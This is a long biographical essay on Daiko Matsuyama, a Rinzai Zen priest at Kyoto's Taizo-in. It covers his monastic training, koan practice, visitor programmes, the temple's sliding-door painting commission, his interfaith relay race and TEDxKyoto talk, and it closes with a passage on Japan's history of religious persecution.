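# Daiko Matsuyama: the training, temple work and public career of a Kyoto Zen priest

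## Childhood, university and monastic training, 1978 to 2007

Daiko Matsuyama, born in Kyoto in 1978, is a Zen priest and the deputy head priest (*fuku-jushoku*) of Taizo-in, a temple inside the Myoshin-ji complex in the west of the city. Some English sources translate his title as "deputy abbot" or "deputy chief priest". He has held the post since 2007, according to *Rev. Daiko Matsuyama*, his visiting lecturer profile at Stanford University. He very probably still holds it, because Kyoto Travel's *reconnect with your senses at a zen temple*, which was online in July 2026, gives him the same title and offers private tours with him as guide, though the interview on the page dates from June 2021.

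Matsuyama belongs to Rinzai, one of the main schools of Japanese Zen Buddhism. The school is named after the ninth-century Chinese master Linji (Rinzai in Japanese) and is best known for the koan, a question or short exchange that a teacher gives to a trainee, who must come back and answer it in person. Soto, the other major school, emphasizes zazen more, which is seated meditation with regulated posture and breathing, though Rinzai monks also sit for hours a day. Japanese Rinzai has fourteen branches, and Myoshin-ji is the headquarters of the largest. The cloistered emperor Hanazono founded it in 1337 by converting his villa into a temple. According to Myoshin-ji's *History*, the complex now has forty-six subtemples and more than 3,400 affiliated temples elsewhere, and the whole branch has about 7,000 monks.

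A subtemple (*tatchu*) is a temple on the grounds of a larger one, with its own priest and buildings. Taizo-in dates from 1404 and its present structure from 1597. Kyoto Travel calls it the oldest subtemple in the complex, but this is hard to reconcile with Myoshin-ji's published chronology, which dates the emperor's founding of Gyokuho-in on the same grounds to 1338.

Japanese Buddhist priests may marry, and a temple commonly passes from father to son. Toryo Ito, who holds a similar post at another Kyoto temple, recalls in Asia Society's *Interview with Toryo Ito, Vice Chief Monk, Ryosoku-in Temple* that his father and grandfather were both monks, but that his own path was not a straight one. A son who wants to take over must first train in a monastery. By around 2000, many of the monks in Rinzai monasteries were there for this reason, and they stayed two or three years before leaving to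 run a temple.

### Family, school and university

Matsuyama's early life is on record mainly in his own words. He told Kyoto Travel that as a small child he would come home on the preschool bus and whisk himself a bowl of matcha, the powdered green tea. Matsuyama, in *A significant role of religions*, a talk he gave at TEDxKyoto at the age of thirty-five, described being born in a Kyoto temple as a monk's son and then going to a Catholic junior high school and a Catholic senior high school. He called this very unusual for a boy of his background, and added that family, relatives and friends had all supported it. (A landlady he met in Ireland as a student took it less calmly.)

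*Zen Means Simplicity*, an IHCSA Café interview from 2009 or later, gives the fullest account of what came next. Matsuyama's father insisted that he should not become a "frog at the bottom of a well", a proverbial image of someone who mistakes a narrow view for the whole world, so he went to university in Tokyo. For the first two years he lodged at a temple there and helped out while attending classes, and he joked to the interviewer that he had not had much chance to enjoy campus life. He says he clearly decided to become a priest during his student years. At about the same time it became certain that he would succeed his father, but he wanted to do a little more first and got permission to go on to graduate school.

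He studied agriculture, working on sake as an undergraduate at the University of Tokyo and on the "multiple functions" of farming as a graduate student. The term refers to the idea that farms, besides producing goods for sale, help to preserve the natural environment, prevent disasters (a rice paddy holds back storm water, for instance) and form a landscape that people find beautiful. He has also described a student experiment on the taste of curry, which he used years later in an argument about religion.

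The biographical note to Matsuyama's *Japan as ONLY one*, an essay for the company Amano Enzyme, dates the end of his graduate course to 2003. Its account of the degree, the monastery and the 2007 appointment matches the Stanford University profile almost phrase for phrase. Both texts probably draw on one biography that Matsuyama or his temple supplied, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

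### Heirin-ji

After graduate school he entered Heirin-ji, a Rinzai temple in Niiza, Saitama Prefecture, just outside Tokyo. Myoshin-ji has had its own training monastery since the Meiji era (1868–1912), so he could perhaps have trained next door to home. Going away would fit his father's advice about the frog, though that is a guess. Heirin-ji still trains monks. The travel article *Rinzai Zen Buddhist Compound in Saitama* (Walker, 2026) describes its wooded grounds and old graveyard, and monks maintaining them.

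In *The Role and the Present Significance of Koans*, a chapter in a handbook on Zen and behavioural health, Matsuyama (2017) described how applicants enter a Rinzai monastery. The applicant spends three days at the entrance with his forehead lowered to the floor, then meditates for four more days in the *tangaryo*, a room that no sunlight reaches. This is a test of his determination, and only afterwards may he join the meditation hall as an *unsui*, a trainee monk, and meet the master. The chapter covers Rinzai monasteries in general and does not describe Matsuyama's own admission.

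Matsuyama has described the daily routine of his training to IHCSA Café, and his account is the only source for it. The monks got up at 3 in the morning and read sutras for an hour. Breakfast was a pickled plum and a thin porridge that he estimated contained ten to twenty grains of rice. They then meditated for an hour and a half and did chores around the temple, such as chopping wood and cutting grass, until a short lunch. They worked outdoors again until 5. They meditated from 6, usually until 9, but in the early days he sometimes had to do what he called overtime and got to bed at about midnight.

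On an ordinary day, that comes to about four and a half hours of sitting and roughly ten of manual work. This emphasis on work agrees with what Matsuyama teaches. In Portland Japanese Garden's *An Interview with Rev. Daiko Matsuyama on Gardening and Mindfulness* (2018), he said that monks normally clean for two to three hours every morning, and he classed cleaning, cooking and calligraphy as "moving meditation". He traced the custom to Baizhang Huaihai (720–814), the Chinese master who drew up the basic rules of Zen monastic life and held that a monk who does no work should not eat. He also cited a Zen teaching that struggling in movement is worth a trillion times more than struggling in silent sitting.

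The trainees could not leave the temple for the first half year, and for the remaining three years they could go out for one or two half-days a month. They ate no meat or fish, a rule that Matsuyama says no longer applies to Japanese monks after training. They also could not read newspapers or books. When the IHCSA Café interviewer expressed surprise at this ban because Matsuyama had just come from graduate school, he answered that Zen practice means casting aside everything one has accumulated.

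Matsuyama explains what he gained from the training with a story about a bottle of cola. Families who supported the temple sometimes sent refreshments for the monks, and at twenty-four he cried over a single bottle. He was born in 1978 and finished his degree in 2003, so this must have happened in his first few months of training, quite possibly while he was still confined to the grounds. He concluded that when you cut things away, human beings become extremely simple, and so does the core of their happiness. He later expressed much the same idea as a formula. He called it the most important wisdom he learned in his practice, and said it took him the full three and a half years to really understand it. Anyone so short of food and sleep might cry over a cola, whatever his religion, which is close to Matsuyama's own point, since he says the lesson holds for everybody.

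### Koan practice

Matsuyama told the interviewer little about his own koans, and Zen custom forbids students to share which koan they are working on or how they answered it. In the 2017 chapter, though, he explains koan work at length and calls it the most important part of training at a Rinzai monastery.

Koans began as records that students in China kept of their conversations with the masters they visited. Over time, masters began reusing and polishing old exchanges instead of devising new ones. Dahui Zonggao (1089–1163) turned them into a teaching method. Soon afterwards, Wumen Huikai compiled *The Gateless Gate*, a collection of forty-eight koans, each with a commentary and a verse. All present Rinzai lineages in Japan descend from Hakuin Ekaku (1685–1768), who wrote his own koans, including the famous one about the sound of one hand clapping.

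The master chooses each koan to suit the student's level, so students don't work through a book in order. A bell calls the trainees every morning and evening, and they run to queue up. Each in turn strikes the bell twice, goes in alone, joins his hands and bows, gives his answer and hears the master's judgement. Matsuyama says the tatami mat by the door shines black from the sweat and finger marks of earlier students. The master is equally severe with novices and veterans. A student whose answer satisfies him gets another koan.

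In "Joshu's Mu", the well-known first case in *The Gateless Gate*, a student asks the master Joshu whether a dog has Buddha nature, roughly the capacity for enlightenment. Joshu replies "Mu", which means "nothing". On Matsuyama's reading, the student is really asking whether he might wake up one day himself, if even a dog has Buddha nature. The reply could mean that the dog has none or that the question is too silly to answer, and the more the student thinks about it, the less he understands. Wumen's advice was to stop treating "Mu" as a claim about whether something exists, and to carry the word about all day like a hot iron ball that one can neither swallow nor get rid of. Matsuyama thinks this takes a year or two of constant repetition. The student should eventually lose the habit of dividing the world into himself and everything else. Matsuyama insists that this is not nihilism and that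 the student is not being told to empty his mind.

In the fourteenth case, two groups of monks quarrel over a cat, and the master Nansen picks it up and threatens to kill it unless one of them can speak up. No one can, and he kills it. Matsuyama takes the cat as a metaphor for the self that the monks cling to while they meditate. He concedes that such stories make Zen look cruel and unreasonable, but says that the unreasonableness, at least, is deliberate.

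Matsuyama explains the purpose of a koan mostly through images. He compares it to a finger pointing at the moon, or to a ladder that one climbs to a rooftop and must then come down again, because, he says, enlightenment that serves only the monk's own satisfaction is worth nothing. He also gives a practical reason for using koans. In Zen that relies on silent meditation, a student may believe he has achieved realization and nobody can easily check, but with a koan the master can test him twice a day.

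Matsuyama acknowledges the risk that koans can become mere knowledge. No description of tea can convey its taste, and he tells of a Japanese painter who had never seen a tiger, worked from what others had told him, and produced a cat. The ban on sharing answers is meant to prevent this, but it may not work very well. Monks who need only the qualification usually stay two or three years, which covers a fraction of the full course, and for many of them koan work may amount to little more than solving riddles and learning a ritual language. Matsuyama stayed somewhat longer, for three and a half years, but his was still a priest's training, and neither profile credits him with *inka*, the formal acknowledgement by which a master names a spiritual heir.

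The test is also limited because only a master can mark it, so an outsider cannot tell a correct answer from one that merely pleased the teacher. Matsuyama himself writes that no one can prove that even the Buddha was enlightened, and that Buddhists choose the path anyway.

Matsuyama was writing for therapists and researchers, and he spends part of the chapter arguing with them. He thinks much Western mindfulness is practised for a gain, such as relief from suffering or a better marriage, even when its teachers say they have moved beyond that. He describes Zen as "doing" without knowing whether the doing leads anywhere, though he does not call it superior. He gives an example from the temple where he serves. A master complained that his writing brush had worn out, and a student offered to get a new one. The master told him not to be silly, and to untie the old brush, pick out the long strands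 and make a new one from them. The student did so, and Matsuyama writes that he will not forget the vitality with which the young man finished the job. The story only weakly supports his argument, since many people enjoy making things without practising Zen, but it shows that by a koan outside the interview room he means a task that looks absurd until somebody does it.

### The walk back to Kyoto

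After his time at Heirin-ji, Matsuyama walked home from Niiza to Kyoto. He told IHCSA Café that the journey took twenty-eight days and that he begged for alms on the way, though his own account is again the only source. The old highways between Tokyo and Kyoto run about 500 kilometres, so he would have covered some eighteen kilometres a day, a believable pace for someone stopping to beg. The walk also suited his status as an *unsui*, a term shortened from a phrase about drifting clouds and flowing water that originally described monks who travelled from one master to the next. His three and a half years of training began in the spring of 2003, so he probably made the walk around the autumn of 2006. In 2007 he became deputy head priest of Taizo-in.

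## Opening Taizo-in to visitors and new art, from 2007

Taizo-in, where Matsuyama took up his post in 2007, is one of the few subtemples of Myoshin-ji open to the public all year. Hatano Shigemichi, a warlord from the province of Echizen who lived in Kyoto, founded it in 1404 for Muin Soin, the third head of Myoshin-ji, whom he revered. The shogun Ashikaga Yoshimitsu had by then suppressed Myoshin-ji and changed its name, and its monks had to leave. According to *2025京都展*, a Kyoto Travel flyer for an art exhibition, the Zen temple Daitoku-ji invited Muin to move there. He refused, went into seclusion in Nishinomiya, and kept away from powerful people for the rest of his life. Taizo-in burned down with the rest of Myoshin-ji in the Onin War, a civil war of the 1460s and 1470s, and the priest Kinen rebuilt it more than a century later.

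Taizo-in's best-known possession is Hyonen-zu ("Catching a Catfish with a Gourd"), an ink painting by the monk Josetsu from about 1415. The shogun Yoshimochi, Yoshimitsu's son, set its theme as a riddle, asking how to catch a slippery catfish with a smooth gourd. In the painting, an old man in ragged clothes stands by a winding stream and holds out a gourd towards a catfish, with bamboo in the foreground and misty mountains behind him. Above the picture are answers in Chinese verse by thirty-one Zen priests.

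Moriya, in *Taizoin Temple, Kyoto*, presents the painting as a koan and adds that priests have not made koans and their answers public since around the eighteenth century. The scroll therefore displays the kind of material that trainees must now keep private. SPDY's *The Age of Karesansui in Myoshinji Temple’s Tenzoin Temple*, a visitor's blog post, interprets it as more of an intellectual game between a ruler and an artist. The two readings are compatible, since a priest answering a shogun's question has motives besides enlightenment. The original is now in a museum, according to Kyoto Travel's *Interview with Reverend. Daiko Matsuyama*, and Taizo-in has a replica.

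The painter Kano Motonobu designed the temple's oldest garden, a dry landscape of stones and plants. SPDY dates it to 1546, when Motonobu was nearly seventy, and describes it as a three-dimensional version of one of his paintings. He used only evergreens, such as camellia and pine, so the view hardly changes during the year. Yoko-en, a mid-twentieth-century pond garden of about 3,300 square metres, has weeping cherries in spring, lotuses in summer and red leaves in autumn. Its pond is shaped like a gourd, and a pair of catfish reportedly live in it.

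### Programmes for foreign visitors

Matsuyama was holding classes for foreigners by the time IHCSA Café interviewed him, in 2009 or later. Kyoto Journal's *Zen & the Art of Rejuvenation*, which describes a visit in the late summer of 2011, lists zazen, the tea ceremony and *shojin ryori*, the vegetarian cooking of Buddhist temples, as his offerings. He told IHCSA Café that people with a philosophical interest in Zen wanted the riddles, those who cared about diet wanted the food, and visitors from other Asian countries asked about historical links with their own.

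He also hoped that if foreigners took an interest in Zen, more young Japanese might too. When organisers of international conferences in Kyoto asked for Zen classes, he got Japanese university students to help run them, and the students realized that they had not known about Zen either. He offered no other evidence, and students who volunteer at such a class are probably more curious than most. Still, the effect is plausible, because explaining your own country to a guest can show you how little you know about it.

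In 2009 tourism officials made him an ambassador for "Yokoso! Japan" ("Welcome! Japan"), a campaign to attract foreign tourists. Since 2011 he has also been a Kyoto Travel Omotenashi Ambassador (*omotenashi* means hospitality). Much of the published material about his programmes therefore comes from organisations that want people to visit Kyoto, and it is more reliable on what the programmes involve than on how good they are.

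The smallest programme, "One Drop of Zen", costs 300 yen and takes about seven minutes. It consists of one piece of hard candy in a packet with instructions in Japanese and English. The visitor sits on the veranda of the main hall, facing the garden, with a straight back and relaxed legs, and breathes slowly, four or five times a minute. Once their mind is quiet, they put the candy in their mouth and focus only on it until it dissolves, which takes about thirty breaths. Moriya tasted sour citrus and then grit, and describes the sights and sounds of the garden fading until only the breeze and the rustle of leaves remained.

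The citrus is yuzu from the temple's own trees and the grit is cedar powder. Daimonji Ame, the Kyoto candy shop that makes the sweet with the temple, also adds rosewater and gotu kola, a herb reputed to help meditation. The idea was apparently not Matsuyama's alone. Kyoto Travel's *Experiencing Zen through hard candy* says its writer already had the plan in mind and wanted to try it with him, and that they put it into action in two months.

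The exercise extends Matsuyama's "moving meditation" to eating, on the Zen principle that any activity can be practice if one does only that. He told Moriya that people who concentrate on a sweet or a meal begin to see the value of things they take for granted. He had learned much the same from a bottle of cola. Moriya wrote the article in cooperation with the temple and with ON THE TRIP, whose app includes a free audio guide to Taizo-in narrated by Matsuyama.

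At the other end of the price range, Matsuyama guides private groups before the temple opens or after it closes. The tour operator Wabunka's sales page, *Private Before & After Hours Access to Myoshin-ji Taizo-in*, lists a ninety-minute visit for one to ten people at 150,000 yen, plus 50,000 yen in the autumn peak. The price per person therefore ranges from 15,000 yen in a full group outside the peak to 200,000 yen for someone who comes alone in November.

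The tour includes the abbot's quarters, normally closed to the public, where Matsuyama explains the catfish riddle. (Wabunka promises the fifteenth-century painting itself, but guests very probably see the replica.) Guests walk through the gardens with him, meditate on the veranda, and have matcha and sweets at the end. They can also try raking a garden of fifteen stones, eight for yin and seven for yang, where straight lines are unexpectedly hard to make. Wabunka sells a two-hour version as *Enjoy Seasonal Delights and Japanese Spirituality through a Private After-hours Visit*, which adds a sweet-making lesson from a professional confectioner and starts at 27,400 yen a person.

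### The charge of opportunism

Someone could object that a temple exists for religious practice, and that a priest who gives his early mornings and evenings to paying guests is running a service for tourists. Taizo-in's shop sells catfish charms, T-shirts and a solid perfume that comes with a blessing. The private tour also promises "self discovery", which fits poorly with Matsuyama's own complaint, in his chapter on koans, that much Western mindfulness is practised for some gain. Muin Soin, who would not move to Daitoku-ji, would probably not have given private tours.

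Matsuyama told IHCSA Café that Kyoto's temples should open their doors a little wider and that it would be good to overturn the stereotype a bit, though he did not want people to mistake his view for opportunism. Foreigners had begun to make what he called rather eccentric requests, such as to marry or propose at a temple, and he thought temples should definitely help them. He also planned a place overseas that would combine a Zen hall with a farm growing Kyoto vegetables. People who had meditated and eaten there might then come to Japan on a kind of "holy pilgrimage".

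He gave Wabunka a more religious reason. He said that over thirty years, sightseeing in Kyoto has moved from seeing things to doing them, and more visitors now come looking for spirituality. He senses that they find it hard to face questions in their daily lives such as what they are living for and what happiness is. He hopes that through zazen they will notice that the "information" around them is not reality and get to know the world again through their own senses.

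This defence is incomplete. The argument for opening the temple more widely explains why he lets people in, but not why ninety minutes should cost 150,000 yen, and the religious reason comes from a page selling the tour. But ordinary admission is 600 yen and the candy 300, so nobody needs the private tour to sit on the veranda and look at the garden. The objection seems too strong against the cheap programmes, which do no harm as long as nobody confuses seven minutes with training, but fairer against the way the expensive ones are advertised.

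Opportunists also tend to think in shorter spans than the project that Taizo-in began in 2011.

### The Fusuma-e Project

Fusuma are the sliding doors that divide the rooms of a Japanese building, and fusuma-e are the paintings on them. In the spring of 2011, Taizo-in set out to commission ink paintings for sixty-four new fusuma in its main hall. The temple expected them to last 300 to 400 years.

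The hall already had paintings by Kano Ryokei, a seventeenth-century artist of the Kano school, which was for centuries one of the most respected schools of painters in Kyoto. Scholars paid them little attention until the late 1990s. In their Kansai University survey of Taizo-in's architecture and screen paintings, Nagai, Yamaoka and Nakatani (1999) noted that nobody had yet presented the paintings thoroughly or settled who had made them. The temple stores the old doors during the harsh conditions of summer and winter, but two faded landscapes stay in place on either side of the altar. When Kyoto Journal's writer asked whether they too would come down for preservation, Matsuyama said of course not, because the Buddha is right there.

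New paintings in old temples are not unusual. The Japan Times lists several well-known postwar artists who worked for temples, most of them in *nihonga*, a modern painting style that uses traditional Japanese materials. Hiroshi Senju painted for Daitoku-ji, for example, and Akira Yamaguchi for Byodo-in. Temples have generally chosen established artists, as they did in earlier centuries.

Matsuyama wanted something else. Ryokei's old doors show West Lake in Hangzhou, China, and outside the main hall there are cycads (a subtropical plant) and goats, all of which were exotic to Japanese viewers of the time. Matsuyama told The Japan Times that repeating the idea would be anachronistic and meaningless in an age of international travel, the internet and smartphones. A seventeenth-century monk had almost no chance of seeing West Lake, but a visitor today can look it up while standing in front of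 the door. This is a good argument against painting faraway places for their novelty, but it does not show that the old subjects have lost their other merits. People still like to look at landscapes they could visit.

He proposed instead the five elements that Buddhism teaches make up everything: earth, fire, wind, water and void (*ku*). Each would have its own section of the hall, so that a person sitting before the altar would have the whole universe around them. Matsuyama evidently wanted subjects that a smartphone does not make redundant, whether or not they were purely Japanese, since the elements also came to Japan from abroad.

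The temple formed a panel of judges with Kyoto University of Art and Design to choose the painter. They picked Yuki Murabayashi, a 24-year-old from Kobe, from about thirty young candidates. Matsuyama said she had no formal training in ink painting, and gave her extraordinary speed as one reason for the choice. Her student portfolio, which startled Kyoto Journal's writer, was full of grotesque, cartoonish women in shocking colours, including a skeletal figure plucking a bumblebee from her eye. Murabayashi named her teacher, the pop artist Keiichi Tanaami, as her inspiration. By 2011 she was working mostly in monochrome.

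Under the terms, which followed an old system of patronage, Murabayashi had to live at the temple for the three years of the project, alongside Matsuyama and two disciple priests, to absorb Zen and learn how the temple worked. With her patron standing next to her, she told Kyoto Journal that it was really fun and that everyone was very kind. The temple supplied ink from Nara, brushes from Kyoto and paper from Fukui, all regions known for those crafts, and specialist Kyoto carpenters built the doors. Matsuyama ordered eighty sheets of paper for the sixty-four paintings, leaving sixteen spare for mistakes.

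She spent the first months watching the seasons change and practising. On a separate set of four panels she painted wisteria, white camellias and a stout pigeon, and she showed them in Tokyo that July. She said the painting had taken only a few days, because the ideas take much longer. Work on the real doors was to start in the summer of 2013, and the temple planned to unveil all sixty-four that autumn, so she would have to finish roughly one every day and a half for three months. She had painted the four panels at about that pace, but keeping it up for a whole summer, on doors meant to last for centuries, would be harder. It is unclear whether she met the date, or how visitors and critics received the finished doors. Kyoto Journal predicted a spectacle not to be missed, but it did so two years before the planned unveiling.

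Other temples have since taken similar risks. Kyoto Shimbun's *Noted artists drawing fusuma door pictures in Kyoto temple* (2018) reported that six contemporary artists, including cartoonists and video game art directors, were painting new doors at Shinjuan, a subtemple of Daitoku-ji. Their styles were new to a Zen temple, but unlike Murabayashi, they already had reputations. Nothing indicates that Shinjuan took the idea from Taizo-in.

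Taizo-in has continued to show new art, though on a much shorter timescale. In late 2022 it held an exhibition by six illustrators, several of them from the games industry, who each worked with a motif from Myoshin-ji. According to pixiv's *Reiwa Era*, the concept artist Lownine's motifs were Hyonen-zu and the pond garden. The pictures hung in the temple's tearoom, and to see them visitors had to buy tea and sweets for 500 yen, on top of admission. In 2025 the temple hosted Yurukawafu, an artist who melts and scrapes sheets of foam insulation with soldering irons, metal brushes and sometimes chemicals, then lights the uneven surface from behind to create a picture in light and shadow. Matsuyama's role in these two exhibitions is unclear.

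## Interfaith work and the case for religious tolerance, 2011 to 2014

In 2011, the year Taizo-in began its fusuma-e project, Matsuyama had an audience with the pope. This must have been Benedict XVI, who was pope from April 2005 to February 2013, according to the Vatican. According to the biographical note to Matsuyama's Amano Enzyme essay, he went on behalf of Japanese Zen, and Stanford University calls him "a young representative of the Zen Sect in Japan". Neither source explains who chose him. As a deputy head priest in his early thirties, he had no formal authority to speak for the Zen schools, so a senior body probably sent him, perhaps as part of a group.

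The biographical note explicitly gives the date as 2011, which is more likely to be right than the date implied by Matsuyama's 2014 TEDxKyoto talk. In the talk's English subtitles, he says that the pope had invited him to the Vatican "for the past two years", which would point to 2012 or later and might even mean that the pope was Francis. But he was speaking Japanese, and the translator may have made a mistake.

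No known Vatican report names him. One possible occasion is the October 2011 gathering in Assisi. Benedict invited leaders of many religions to it and afterwards received their delegations at the Vatican. That would fit the year, the place and the word "representative", but it is a guess.

Zen monks and nuns had been visiting Catholic Europe for decades by then. Kirchner's *The 2003 East-West Spiritual Exchange* traces the visits to the late 1970s, when nearly fifty Japanese Buddhist monks and nuns each spent about a month in Catholic monasteries. Christian and Zen monastics have exchanged visits every few years since, and in 2003 six Zen monks and a nun went to Italy for three weeks. The exchange can't easily explain Matsuyama's audience, because in 2011 it was the Christians' turn to travel. Monastero di Bose's *Monastic experience in Japan* describes five of them arriving that September.

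Kyoto also had its own interfaith tradition, a summit of religious leaders held every year since 1987 on Mount Hiei, the Tendai Buddhist mountain above the city. Benedict XVI (2012), in *Message of His Holiness Benedict XVI for the 25th Anniversary*, thanked the head of the Tendai school for the summit's contribution to dialogue. Van Bragt, in *An East-West Spiritual Exchange*, began his account of the first monastic visits with an unnamed Rinzai priest's remark that Christianity and Buddhism "cannot be compared, but they can meet". Matsuyama's next project was a meeting that involved little comparison of religions.

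### The interfaith ekiden

An ekiden is a long-distance relay race in which runners pass a sash to the next member of their team. The organisers of the Kyoto Marathon trace the sport to 27 April 1917, when the first teams left Sanjo Ohashi bridge in Kyoto for Ueno in Tokyo. The teams covered more than 500 kilometres in three days. Matsuyama had walked roughly the same distance in twenty-eight days.

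The interfaith version took place on 16 February 2014, alongside the third Kyoto Marathon. The Japanese news site Christian Today (2014) reported that forty religious people took part, among them Christians, Buddhists and Muslims. They formed ten teams of four and divided the marathon course into four legs. Each team had members of different religions, so no religion could beat another. The route ran from an athletics park in the west of the city to Heian Shrine, and each runner covered about ten and a half kilometres if the legs were equal. In his talk, Matsuyama described an example team in which a Shinto priest starts, a Buddhist monk and a Christian minister follow, and a Muslim imam finishes.

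He had three reasons for preferring a race to a conference. He thought that talking in a meeting room does little to make people understand one another. A race happens in the open, where anyone can see what it means. And because the only thing to do is run, young people inevitably take an active part, whereas invitations in interfaith work tend to go to elderly leaders.

The runners seem to have agreed with him. One told the Yomiuri newspaper that it felt good to sweat together towards the finish, and that a sash passed on by people of another religion had a certain weight. Social psychologists would find this plausible, since contact between groups tends to reduce prejudice most when people cooperate as equals towards a common goal. But clergy who volunteer for an interfaith relay probably had little prejudice to begin with. Running together also doesn't resolve disagreements, so two communities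 in dispute over a burial ground or a school would still have to sit down and discuss it at some point.

Matsuyama told his audience that he had proposed the event. According to TEDxKyoto's description of the talk, he "helped organize" the event after taking part in an ekiden in Luxembourg. SoraNews24's *So a Muslim, a Christian and a Buddhist enter a marathon race* (2013) reports that fifty people from eleven countries and seven religions ran an interfaith race at the Luxembourg Marathon in June 2012, and that Kyoto sent a city worker to watch. The Japan Buddhist Federation was also interested, and officials hoped to promote world peace and the city of Kyoto. Matsuyama may well have put the plan to the city, but he was adapting something he had seen abroad.

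Luxembourg held its race again, almost certainly in 2013. The Ilford Recorder, a local paper in east London, reported that ten members of a Sikh running club completed the full marathon there as part of an "Inter Faith Marathon for a United World", and that the 102-year-old runner Fauja Singh accompanied them. There is no sign of a second race in Kyoto. The City of Kyoto's *京都マラソン2025大会の総括及び2026大会の概要について* (2025), a report on the 2025 marathon, lists the marathon, a relay for pairs and a wheelchair race, but no interfaith event. Matsuyama said in 2014 that a movement for harmony was growing throughout the world through such races, but two cities are thin evidence for that, especially as Kyoto apparently stopped holding its race.

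### The Dalai Lama in Kyoto

Two months after the race, Matsuyama met the Dalai Lama. According to his biographical note, the two held talks in 2014, at which Matsuyama represented young Japanese religious leaders. He told the TEDxKyoto audience that the Dalai Lama had invited him that April to take part in a symposium in Kyoto.

This was very probably "Mapping the Mind", a dialogue between scientists and Buddhist scholars at the Kyoto Hotel Okura on 11 and 12 April. The programme, Mind & Life Institute's *Mapping the Mind* (2014), lists twelve talks, on subjects from early Buddhism to care robots, but does not include Matsuyama among the speakers or organisers. The Dalai Lama's staff published accounts of the two days, which do not mention him either. He may have attended as a guest and spoken with the Dalai Lama outside the sessions, for instance at the banquet on the first evening. They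 could also have met elsewhere, as the Dalai Lama had reached Kyoto by 10 April. A guest could fairly use Matsuyama's own word, "participate", but readers of the profiles might assume he had a larger role.

The Dalai Lama's remarks there were close to Matsuyama's own view. According to the Office of the Dalai Lama's *Mapping the Mind* (2014), he told the meeting that all religious traditions talk about love, compassion, contentment and tolerance, and that their different philosophies exist to support practising these values. Remarks by Yoshiro Imaeda, a Japanese scholar of Tibetan Buddhism, were less comfortable for a Japanese priest to hear. Imaeda recalled that his father had no idea what he was reciting at the family altar, and that the monk who visited every month could not explain it either. He described Japanese monks as professionals, particularly in funerals. The Dalai Lama laughed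 and replied that 99% of Tibetans didn't have much idea what Buddhism was about either, and that Buddhists now have to study.

### The TEDxKyoto talk

Matsuyama gave his talk in 2014. His references to the race as "this February" and the symposium as "this April" place it after April, but the exact day is uncertain. The talk lasts about fourteen minutes and contains his fullest argument for religious tolerance.

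He began the talk with the Irish landlady of a bed and breakfast where he had stayed. When he told her about his schooling, she turned pale and asked why his country allowed such things. She said that in Ireland no excuse would save his life. She was surely exaggerating, but Matsuyama was a student around the time of the 1998 peace agreement in Northern Ireland, and she had lived through decades in which people there were killed for belonging to the wrong religious community. He said he had been too young to answer her then, and in effect he answers her in the talk.

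Many Japanese celebrate Christmas, listen to temple bells on New Year's Eve and visit a Shinto shrine in the first days of January. Matsuyama compared this mix, which foreigners may call unprincipled, to *kaiseki*, the traditional Japanese meal of many small courses. It has no main dish, whereas the courses of a Western dinner lead up to one. He said the Japanese likewise do not rank religions but value the morals they all share, and that their attitude is "respect for something" more than "believe in something". Myoshin-ji's monks often recite sutras to Shinto deities, and many Buddhist temples have a shrine on the grounds.

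Matsuyama expected people to object that Japanese Buddhism is no longer Buddhism, since its monks marry and eat meat. Their work centres on memorial services and teaching good manners, while monks in South-East Asia concentrate on rules, study and meditation. He said an Indian visitor might not recognise the religion, just as the visitor might not recognise Japan's mild, sweet curry. But he argued that Japanese curry is still curry, cooked in a sauce and eaten with rice or bread, and that Japanese Buddhism likewise keeps the core of the Buddha's teaching.

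Here he described the experiment from his agriculture degree. Thirty students from different cultures tasted a Japanese and an Indian curry in a hot, humid room, like Japan in summer, and twenty preferred the Japanese one. On another day the same students tasted both in a hot, dry room meant to resemble India, and twenty preferred the Indian one. He concluded that climate shapes food, and that climate, history and culture shape religion.

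Twenty out of thirty is not overwhelming, since coin tosses would produce a result at least that high about one time in twenty. The number of people who switched would be more informative, but he did not mention it. Because the same people tasted both times, at least ten must have switched from the Japanese curry to the Indian. Chance is a poor explanation if nobody switched the other way, but the totals also allow for ten people having done so, which would make the result weak. By his account everyone did the humid room first, so the change might come from tasting the spices a second time. One recipe of each kind also can't represent two cuisines, and he was recalling a student exercise more than ten years later.

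Even a perfect version of the experiment would only be evidence about taste in curry. The students' preference changed when they walked into a different room, but people do not change religion because of an afternoon's humidity. The comparison illustrates that religions change as they travel, which historians would accept anyway, but it does not address the landlady's worry. A Catholic who believes in the resurrection thinks it happened, and that this is as true in Japan as in Ireland, whereas a preference for one curry over another cannot be true or false. Asking her to treat her faith as one option among many is asking her to give up part of it, and Matsuyama did not really acknowledge this.

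Matsuyama ended by hoping that Japan's tolerant view would spread throughout the world, but this is in tension with his argument that every religious outlook suits the place that formed it. If so, Japanese tolerance might not suit other countries. His best answer, in the same talk, was that the purpose of religion is to give people a sense of security, and that the method "shouldn't be only one". On that reading, he wants other countries to allow several methods, but they need not copy Japan's. His example was a radio programme in Amagasaki, near Osaka, on which a monk, a Shinto priest and a Christian minister discuss callers' problems and work out answers together. He thought it reassured listeners to hear that a problem has more than one solution.

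### Tolerance and the historical record

Matsuyama also said that differences among religions "rarely cause any trouble" in Japan. This is not true of the country's past, and some of the worst counterexamples happened in Kyoto.

The warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered Christian missionaries out of Japan in 1587. Ten years later he had twenty-six Christians crucified in Nagasaki, after his men paraded most of them through Kyoto. The Tokugawa shogunate banned the religion nationwide in 1614, and in 1619 it burned fifty-two Christians, including children, beside the Kamo river in Kyoto. The ban lasted until 1873. In its final years the authorities deported more than 3,000 hidden Christians from Urakami, a village near Nagasaki, and some 600 of them died in exile.

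Buddhist temples helped to enforce the ban on Christianity. The shogunate required households to register with a temple, whose priest certified that they were not Christian. Registration tied families to temples for generations, and funerals and memorial services became the centre of the relationship. This policing was part of the history behind the kind of Buddhism that Matsuyama presented as the product of 1,500 years of adaptation to Japanese soil.

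Buddhists then became the target in 1868, when the new Meiji government, which wanted Shinto as the basis of the state, ordered shrines to separate themselves from Buddhism. The order did not call for violence, but local officials and crowds in many regions smashed statues, burned scriptures and closed temples. The Satsuma domain, in the far south, abolished all of its temples, more than a thousand. Persecution continued after the Meiji era. In 1935 police raided Omoto, a new religion based in Kyoto Prefecture, and later dynamited its buildings.

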